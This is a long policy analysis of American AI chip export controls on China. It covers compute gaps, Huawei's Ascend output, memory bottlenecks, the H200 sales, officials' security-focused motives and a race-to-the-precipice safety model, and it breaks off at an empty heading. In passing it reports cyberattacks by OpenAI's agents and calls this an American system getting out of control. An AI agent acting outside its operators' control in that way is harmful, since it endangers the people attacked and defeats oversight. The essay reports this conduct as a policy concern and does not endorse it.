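The lag is shorter than we would expect from the compute gap. By the conversion in the previous section, a sevenfold gap implies a lead of 17 months, while a lead of 7 or 8 months corresponds to a gap of less than threefold. There is little sign that China has compensated by concentrating its chips in one company. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A more likely explanation is that following takes less compute than leading. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, as Anthropic complains, and they can skip experiments that others have shown to be dead ends. These shortcuts would help much less if a Chinese company tried to take the lead.

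Supporters of the controls also have to explain why the lag has not clearly grown since 2022, even though the rules became much stricter. One possible reason is that the controls take years to have their full effect, because chips last for years and Chinese developers were still training on A800s and H800s they had bought legally before October 2023. If that is the reason, the lag should grow as those chips age. If it has not grown by the end of 2027, the case that chip controls hold back the best Chinese models will look much weaker.

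Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours the controls, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also described limited access to chips as their main constraint. Companies that have fallen behind can use a shortage as an excuse, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes. A company that could easily get good chips would have little reason to use such a supplier.

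A few months seems the most reasonable guess for how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The factor of 1.8 that remains after accounting for the difference in spending converts to about 5 months, or perhaps 2 or 3 if the conversion overstates this part of the gap as much as it overstates the whole. The delay could be at most the full measured lag of 7 or 8 months, and only if Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls. A few months is less than the 6 months in the previous section's invented example, though stricter enforcement could lengthen the delay.

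### Huawei's chips

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The newest Ascend, the 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh that of the B300, a current Blackwell chip. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s in processing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

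Other analysts reach similar estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive. It still estimated that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites figures that imply 1 to 2% for 2026.

Huawei's chips compare worst with Nvidia's on processing power. If an Ascend 950 with fast memory costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers about a third as much processing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a trained model is responding to users. Huawei also links far more chips into one system. It plans a maximum of 8,192 this year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, the links between distant Ascend chips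 are shared, so congestion can slow data transfer unless the software spreads the work well.

Software has been a serious weakness of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented, and expects that Chinese developers who can get Western chips will prefer them for training for at least a few years.

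### Chinese factories and memory

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the processors in the new Ascend chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and SMIC cannot buy them. It therefore has to print a single layer in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and leaves more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next generation fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

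High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit at present. It consists of memory chips in a stack beside the processor, and the leading makers are in South Korea and the United States. Chinese firms stored more than 10 million foreign stacks before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out this year. Its breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026 makes the dependence clear:

| Chip | Units | Likely memory |
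|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stored or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

So only one in six chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and a third of all the chips need foreign memory. Huawei relied more on foreign parts in 2025, when an examination of its 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Much of the apparent shift to domestic chips was Huawei using up foreign parts.

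SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, will increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch relies on that estimate, but still calculates that Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese memory in 2028. That would be around 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia is growing too. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory production would be 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

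Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is much more bullish. The consultancy expects China to stop relying on foreign suppliers for the most advanced memory in 2028, and for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It acknowledges that processors are "the hard one" because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Epoch's account is more convincing on processors, because it works through each manufacturing limit and because Huawei's own published plans would leave its chips years behind. But forecasts of Chinese manufacturing can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the dates would change if SMIC found a cheaper way around even one or two of these limits.

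Controls on chipmaking machines matter at least as much as controls on chips. Chip controls lead more Chinese customers to want domestic chips, but machine controls limit how many good ones China can make. The MATCH Act, which tries to align Dutch and Japanese rules with American ones, could therefore affect China's shift to domestic chips more than another limit on Nvidia's sales would.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

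The best recent evidence of how Beijing treats American chips is its handling of the H200. Washington had approved the transfer of nearly 880,000 H200s and similar AMD chips by May 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. Around 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

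Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports total revenue of $115.8 billion, so these sales made up about 2%. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

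Beijing's import limits are an obvious possible reason for the decision, since there is little point in adding to a stockpile in Hong Kong. American politics is another. Huang had resigned the week before, the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules, and on the same day Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026), so the decision may not last.

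### What China would have done anyway

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls began in October 2022, so they can't be credited with every Chinese advance since then. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and the Made in China 2025 plan followed in 2015 with targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei released the first version of its Ascend software in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the first AI chip rule, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre-class chips, the same broad class as today's Ascend chips.

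China's chip effort before 2022 was already partly a response to American controls, so it doesn't show what Beijing would have done without them. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld ASML's most advanced machines. Beijing's effort also grew after 2022. The third round of its chip fund, in 2024, was about as large as the first two combined. The controls probably encouraged that increase, though Beijing might have enlarged the fund anyway once AI became so important.

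One way to separate the effect of the controls from that of China's industrial policy is to compare goods that the United States controls with goods that it doesn't. If China replaced foreign suppliers just as quickly in ordinary memory, older processors or electric cars, which it could buy freely, industrial policy would be the better explanation. China has advanced quickly in several such industries, which counts against giving the controls most of the credit. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips are harder to make than cars, and even slow progress in chips could be faster than it would have been without the controls.

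A large part of Huawei's growth could come from a boom that benefited every maker of AI chips. Futurum puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 14-fold rise in nine quarters. That is about 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI compute. Huawei's output of compute probably grew somewhat faster than its revenue, because chips get cheaper for a given amount of computing.

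The timing of Huawei's rise is the clearest evidence that the controls matter. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, by rated performance. Epoch attributes this to the pause in official Nvidia sales after Washington tightened the rules on the H20. This is direct evidence that the controls gave Huawei customers, because buyers who could no longer get the H20 bought Huawei's chips instead. It is harder to know whether those customers made Huawei's next chip better than it would have been.

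If Chinese self-reliance were mainly a reaction to the controls, it should weaken when American chips become available again. But when Washington relaxed the rules on the H200, Chinese companies wanted the chips and their government held most of them back. Beijing might have protected its chipmakers even without the controls, or years of controls may have convinced it that Washington could cut off supply again at any time. Either explanation weakens the case that selling chips now will keep China dependent on them.

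### Did the controls backfire?

In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued more mildly that America does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. The reasoning behind these remarks is that China will build its own chips faster if it can't get American ones, and that America will then lose both the sales and the influence that comes with them.

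The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, similarly argues that the controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and their own chip supply. Epoch accepts part of this argument. It describes a cycle in which a shortage of Nvidia chips sends Chinese developers to Huawei, whose engineers can then find and fix problems with its software, which attracts more developers. For now the cycle is at an early stage, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

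Huang's claim is right about the present only if China has more compute with the controls than it would have had without them, which is very unlikely. Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3.4 million H200-class chips to Chinese-linked customers, while Huawei's entire 2026 production is equivalent to about 880,000 of those chips. Even if Huawei made all of its Ascend chips because of the controls, which it did not, China would have gained only about a quarter of what those customers sought. The applications may overstate demand, and Beijing would have blocked some of the imports. But the applications would have to overstate demand about fourfold for the two amounts to be equal.

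Nvidia's lost market share is good evidence of harm to Nvidia, but it doesn't measure Chinese capability. Huawei can take half the market and Chinese developers can still be worse off, if that market has shrunk or would have been several times larger with free trade.

Huang's claim is stronger as a forecast. The Rhodium study has two scenarios that make it possible to test. In one, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap also depends on how well Chinese chipmakers expand their production. The lead in brackets uses the same rough conversion as before, which has overstated the actual lag in models:

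| Policy | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (17 months) | 5 times (14 months) | 3 times (10 months) |
| Strict | 12 times (22 months) | 17 times (25 months) | 5 times (14 months) |

Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls produce the strong Chinese industry and looser ones keep it weak. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold under both policies. On these numbers, the worst that indigenization can do by 2030 is cancel the benefit of strict controls, and America would have had a much larger lead in the meantime. If strict controls increase Chinese production only modestly, they leave America with a much larger lead in 2030 than looser ones would. It does help Huang's argument that in the transactional case, American companies could switch off much of China's compute.

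The controls have not backfired yet. They have shifted Chinese demand to Huawei, as Huang says, but Huawei cannot meet most of it, in large part because of the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Huang's argument also applies much better to chips than to the machines. A government that accepted it could let Nvidia sell chips to China and still block sales of the machines needed to make competing chips.

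### What indigenization would mean for safety

A Chinese chip industry could narrow the American lead and also make AI harder to regulate, which matters to anyone worried about catastrophe. The United States and its partners can attach conditions to today's best AI chips because so few companies make them. They could limit the size of data centres, require chips to report their location, or stop supplying a developer that ignored an agreement.

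These methods would not work on an Ascend chip made entirely from Chinese parts. Washington could not force Huawei to add a location check or to refuse to supply a Chinese laboratory. Inspectors could still count such chips if Beijing let them in, and large data centres are hard to hide. In November, Epoch estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, even though it has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But Washington would lose the option of imposing limits without Beijing's consent, along with some of the pressure that might persuade Beijing to agree to them.

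That loss is still small. Huawei's output is a few per cent of Nvidia's, and a third of it uses foreign memory. But small shares can be misleading, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on whether someone else has a better one. Epoch's optimistic forecast has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, compared with about 20 million in the whole world at the end of 2025. China could be far behind America and still have more than enough domestic compute to build systems as dangerous as today's best, particularly as training methods improve.

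Smuggled chips have a similar disadvantage for safety, since the authorities don't know where they are. Rented chips are the easiest to supervise, because the owner can see who is using them and cut off access. The November rule lengthens the American lead by removing a large source of Chinese compute, but it may also push Chinese developers from the chips Americans can monitor best to ones they can't monitor at all. The national security debate mostly ignores this trade-off.

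### Three years or ten

Much of the disagreement about the controls is about when AI will become powerful enough for the lead to matter most. ICLE's policy brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats timelines as the fundamental question in the debate, and the Rhodium study explains the two current camps the same way. Anthropic and many of the officials who favour strict controls expect AI to start building its own successors soon, perhaps within months, and think America must keep its advantage through that period. Huang regards AI building its successors as another step in the technology's normal development.

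If the critical period comes before about 2029, China's effort to build its own chip industry hardly matters, because Chinese factories can't replace the missing chips in time. The controls will have served their purpose even if they fail in 2032. Someone with this view should favor enforcing the rules as strictly as possible now, including against chip smuggling and renting.

If it comes after 2035, the controls look much worse. By then China may well have its own extreme ultraviolet machines and plenty of advanced memory. The few months gained in the 2020s would matter little, and the United States would have used up its influence over Chinese compute before needing it. But this argument depends on the claim that the controls bring Chinese self-sufficiency forward by years, and there is little evidence for that. If China was going to become self-sufficient by 2035 regardless, the United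 States would have lost that influence even without the controls.

The years in between are the hardest to judge. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by electricity use, will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031, so the controls might still be working then. Rhodium's estimates for 2030 vary far more, from a 17-fold gap to a fivefold one under the same strict policy. Most of that difference depends on whether Chinese factories can solve their problems with memory and with printing fine circuits, which no one outside them can reliably predict.

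Which controls are worth having also depends on when dangerous AI might arrive. Someone who expects it within three years should care most about the chips China can get now, while someone who expects it in ten should care more about chipmaking tools and about keeping Chinese developers on compute that an agreement could still cover. The second person could consistently oppose a ban on H200s and support the strictest limits on chipmaking tools.

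## Do the controls serve American advantage more than safety?

Judged by the stated aims of the officials and legislators behind them, the controls clearly serve American advantage more than safety. These policymakers have justified the controls almost entirely by China's military, its surveillance of its own people and the need for the United States to stay ahead, and have hardly mentioned accidents or loss of control. The controls could still make AI safer, even if that wasn't their purpose. But policymakers' aims affect which chips the government restricts, what it will accept in return for lifting a restriction, and how it treats the American developers who buy most of the chips.

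### What officials say the controls are for

The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), begins by saying that advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines help China modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. Its military examples include faster planning and logistics, autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Its main human rights example is AI that tracks citizens. The reason closest to catastrophic risk is nuclear weapons, where the concern is that Chinese weapons designers will have better computers. None of the reasons concerns an accident or a model that its developer can't control.

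Sullivan (2022) had set out the strategy three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced logic and memory chips Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He said that year's restrictions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He took this as proof that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

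Officials' silence in 2022 about accidents is weak evidence of what they cared about. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, and few politicians were talking about losing control of AI. Export control law also rests on national security and foreign policy, so officials would probably have argued in those terms even if they were worried about accidents. The same silence in 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain.

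*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Three of its 30 headings concern export controls. The full text, which the think tank Center for a New American Security annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), justifies denying compute to adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. The plan also states that developers often can't explain a model's output, and it proposes research on controlling AI and planning for AI incidents. But it gives the military and intelligence uses of reliable AI as the main reason for that research, and it doesn't connect the research to chips.

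Witnesses in Congress have mostly repeated these reasons. In January 2026 Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, read the plan's sentences on compute to a House committee and then admitted copying them word for word. At the same hearing, a witness said China's lack of advanced chips was the main thing keeping it from overtaking America, according to testimony published by FDD (2026), another think tank. Feith (2026) defended the controls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* as a way to preserve technological, economic and security advantages. Abby Warren, President Trump's nominee to oversee export controls, promised in July to keep American technology from aiding adversaries' military ambitions, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

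In his opening statement at the hearing on 3 December, Scott used the phrase "national security" ten times and mentioned a race five times, according to the transcript Hendrix published. He never mentioned accidents. He spoke of a race to "control machine intelligence", but he meant which country would control it. Huang accepted the same goal. In his written statement, he mentioned national security five times and said that America must win the global AI competition. He referred to AI safety only once, as something researchers can improve by examining open models, which anyone can download. Warren called for limits on AI development, but separately from her case against the chip sales.

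| Document | Military or security threat | Leading or winning | Commercial position | Accident or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule, stated reasons | Main reason | Only as China's ambition | No | No |
| Sullivan's speech, 2022 | Yes | Main reason | Yes | No |
| Action Plan, passages on export controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though other passages touch on it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, certifications | Yes | Yes | Supply for American customers | No |
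| Scott's opening statement, 2026 | Main reason | Yes | Secondary | No |
| Huang's written statement, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety once, as a benefit of open models |

The advantage in these documents is mostly strategic. Commercial interests often weigh against the controls, which reduce American chipmakers' sales. Turkel warns in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that overly strict rules would push foreign buyers towards Huawei, and the Action Plan proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. So it is misleading to describe the chip controls as protection for American industry.

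Human rights are another separate aim. Turkel notes that in October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI and surveillance firms over repression in the Uyghur region, the first time it had explicitly given human rights as its reason for restricting Chinese companies. Someone could support those restrictions without caring about American dominance or runaway AI.

### What a rule made only for safety would look like

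A rule designed only to prevent an AI catastrophe would depend mainly on what a developer is building. It might cover anyone who trains a model above a certain size, or whose model shows dangerous abilities in tests, such as helping to design a virus. It would require safeguards, outside inspection or a delay before the developer went further. Chip suppliers could still help enforce the rule by refusing to serve a developer that broke it. The developer's country would matter only if it affected the danger, for instance because its government kept inspectors out.

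The existing controls depend first on who the buyer is. If a Chinese developer offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and to hold back any model that failed a safety test, none of the four certifications in the AI OVERWATCH Act would take that offer into account. An American developer with no safeguards could buy the same chips for a data centre in Texas without a licence. The October 2022 rule makes a similar distinction inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would refuse most licence applications by default, but it made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain other countries.

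Some of this contrast comes from the limits of export law, which can't cover a sale from Nvidia in California to a customer in Texas. A government worried about safety could sensibly use export law abroad and a different law at home, so whether it has a domestic law is a better test of its priorities. Without a domestic law, its rules don't cover most of the world's AI compute or the developers of the most capable models.

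### The consistency objection

Anyone who opposes chip sales to China on safety grounds has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to sales to American developers. A developer with more compute can build more capable models, which can do more damage if their safeguards fail. American developers have the most compute and the best models, so they will probably be the first to build one that could cause a catastrophe, and selling them chips helps them build it sooner. If it is wrong to sell chips to DeepSeek because it might one day lose control of a model, it seems at least as wrong to sell them to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are months closer to building such a model.

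The Trump administration accepts an important part of this argument. The Action Plan says, in its passage on testing models for security risks, that because America leads, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have later. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down, also involved an American system getting out of control first.

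The economics of the chip trade strengthen the objection. While chips are scarce, one that Nvidia can't sell to China will often go to an American data centre, where it may still indirectly improve Chinese models through distillation. Licensed sales to China were recently only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia does wrong by supplying developers who might lose control of AI, it does most of that wrong through its other sales. The three chip bills would not restrict its sales to developers in the United States.

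Amodei and others who make the safety case can reply that chips for the follower do a different kind of harm, because they shorten the lead that the leader needs to slow down safely. The strength of this reply depends on how much of that lead the leader uses to slow down.

Suppose the leader is on course to reach a dangerous level of ability before the follower, and delays by a share *s* of the gap between them. A shipment of chips that speeds up the leader by *a* days also lengthens the gap by *a* days. The leader then waits *s* × *a* days longer, so the time available for safety work falls by (1 − *s*) × *a* days. If the same shipment instead speeds up the follower by *b* days, the gap shrinks by *b* days and the time for safety work falls by *s* × *b* days.

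The follower gains more from each shipment because it has fewer chips to begin with. With a sevenfold difference in compute, roughly that between the United States and China, a shipment that would speed up the leader by one day would speed up the follower by about seven. The time lost for safety work is then:

| Share of its lead that the leader spends waiting | Loss if the leader gets the chips | Loss if the follower gets them |
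|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | None |
| One eighth | 0.9 days | 0.9 days |
| One quarter | 0.75 days | 1.75 days |
| One half | 0.5 days | 3.5 days |

So on these assumptions, selling to China is worse for safety if the American leader waits for more than an eighth of its lead. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is about a sixteenth of a lead of 7 or 8 months. If the difference in compute between the leading companies is closer to threefold, as the short lag in models suggests, the threshold rises to a quarter.

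This calculation is crude. It counts only the time before the first dangerous model and leaves out the added risk of an accident once the follower reaches that level too. Even so, the objection should be taken seriously, because American developers have promised to wait so little that moving a chip from a Chinese buyer to the American leader could easily leave less time for safety work.

### Are American developers easier to regulate?

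Supporters of the controls also reply that American developers, unlike Chinese ones, must answer to Congress and to American courts and regulators. They conclude that a chip is safer in Texas than in Inner Mongolia, even if the developer in Texas has the more dangerous model.

This argument is right about what the government could do, but the government has done little of it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the Action Plan called the Biden administration's measures "dangerous". The plan also told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations before giving it money for AI projects. Congress had just rejected a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and Vivek Chilukuri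 of CNAS thought the administration was using the funding condition to get a similar result.

The plan has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models in partnership with their developers, but doesn't propose giving it the power to block a release. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but gives the state no general power to stop a training run. The companies' other commitments are voluntary. In a June statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren said Congress could no longer be a "bystander" as the risks from AI grew. At the December hearing, she promised to fight for limits in the next Congress, which begins in January.

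Congress may well regulate American developers then, but the wish to win the AI race makes that less likely. The Action Plan treats winning as a reason both to keep chips from China and to free American companies from regulation. Anyone relying on future regulation is hoping that officials will set aside, in domestic policy, the aim that led them to restrict exports.

The consistency objection is therefore strongest against anyone who cites the danger of AI as a reason to restrict China but opposes binding rules for American developers. It is weak against the senators' charge, which is about national security. Amodei has also asked Congress for a law that would allow training runs in America to be blocked, so the policies he advocates are consistent. But his company is one of the developers whose chip purchases the objection is about, and it keeps buying chips while it waits for the law.

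### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The government has used export law against an American developer at least once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, the administration suspended access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

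A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official apparently meant a flaw in the model's safeguards, and said the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

The order was much closer to a safety rule than the chip controls are. It concerned a specific model and a suspected fault that the developer could try to fix, and it affected one of the leading American companies. It also supports the claim that American developers are easier to regulate, since the government took two of the most capable models in the world out of use almost immediately. The government has no comparable power over a Chinese model.

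But export law fitted the problem badly. The order applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard just as well. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from foreigners. The order also restricted who could use the finished models but, as reported, did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training the next one, and much of the risk of losing control would arise during training.

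The government again cited national security, and it acted through a single directive. The official's complaint about trust gave other developers little idea of what would prompt a similar order. A law made for safety would set a standard in advance and apply it to American and foreign users alike.

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework was an earlier attempt at a general export rule for models. It covered chips and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule on weights applied only to certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Keeping weights from thieves and hostile governments helps safety, but the rule did not regulate how safely an American company used its own model in the United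 States.

### Why motive still matters

Blocking a shipment of chips reduces Chinese compute by the same amount whether officials are worried about missiles or runaway AI. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to protect their own position, but it probably made nuclear war less likely. So Nvidia can't rebut the charge that it opposes AI safety just by pointing out that Washington wanted an advantage.

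Motive matters more for how the rules develop. For example, the AI OVERWATCH Act's certification on installed computing power protects only America's lead, while a safety rule would have to consider total compute. If American companies doubled their data centres, the department could approve more sales to China without reducing that lead, and both countries would have more compute to build dangerous systems.

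Officials who value a control for the advantage it brings may also be willing to allow sales in return for payment, as the Trump administration did with the H20 and H200. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reports that the H200 deal led Warren to demand testimony from Huang and the Commerce Secretary. The payment may compensate the Treasury, but it doesn't restrict what a buyer builds. If officials had regarded the H200 mainly as a safety hazard, they would more likely have asked for inspections of the buyers' data centres.

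The government's treatment of the United Arab Emirates raises a similar doubt. In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). Warren connected the decision to an Emirati royal's stake in a Trump cryptocurrency company. Even if that suspicion is wrong, G42 could use the chips to train a dangerous model as easily as a Chinese company could. A safety rule would set conditions on what G42 trained.

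Officials who seek advantage also have no obvious point at which to stop. Someone who wants a lead for safety needs enough time to do the safety work, and could relax the controls afterward. Sullivan wanted the largest lead possible, and also called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. The same reasoning could justify restrictions on many technologies that carry no risk of an AI catastrophe.

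Safety and American advantage sometimes favour the same extension of the controls. The Action Plan proposes controls on the components of chipmaking machines, which would slow China's chip industry and help keep the country's AI developers dependent on chips that other countries can monitor. The two aims conflict most sharply over whether to offer China chips in exchange for verified limits on dangerous AI. A government that cared mainly about safety would have good reason to consider such a deal, while one that wanted the largest possible lead would have much less.

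## Do the controls make the race with China more dangerous?

The controls probably make Beijing more hostile, and they also make it harder for China to win. A race is dangerous when each developer has a reason to cut safety work because a rival might get there first. In formal models of such races, hostility adds to the danger, but a wide gap between the rivals reduces it in only some of them. Critics also say that the controls spoil the chances of a later agreement with China, but the diplomatic record since 2022 supports that claim less than one might expect.

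### The gap and the enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

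A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that gives it the best expected result, given what the others choose.

The danger depends partly on what the teams know about each other. Suppose there are two teams and μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution gains a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises that chance, which is worth more when enmity is high, but it also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. The two effects balance at *s* = μ / 2*e*. With an enmity of 1, both teams choose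 a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper's formulas give these results for other cases:

| Enmity | Neither capability known | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between the teams reduces the danger in every case. The teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak will take more risks.

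The last column is closest to the competition between America and China, since each side can test the models the other releases. There, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If the leader raised it to 0.6, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the follower would cut its safety. When the leader's level is 0.5, the follower has to go below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by trying.

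If export controls widen the gap by half, to 0.45, and enmity stays the same, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. If enmity also rises by half, to 0.9, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. So in this model the controls reduce the risk only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, so the important question is how much Beijing would mind an American victory.

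Rough real-world figures favour the controls here. Chinese models are about 7 or 8 months behind, and the controls may account for about 3 of those months. If months are a fair measure of capability, the controls have widened the gap by about two-thirds, and enmity would have to rise by the same proportion to cancel the benefit. A rise that large is quite possible if Beijing used to be fairly relaxed about who would build powerful AI first, but not if enmity was already above 0.6, because the scale stops at 1.

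American competitors reduce the benefit here too. By the same formula, an American competitor that is a third as far behind the leader as China is, and a third as hostile, limits the leader's safety just as much. Even removing China from the race altogether would not help much. With all capabilities known and enmity at 1, going from six teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 86% to 83%. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more developers also shifts resources towards speed.

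### A follower that still has a chance

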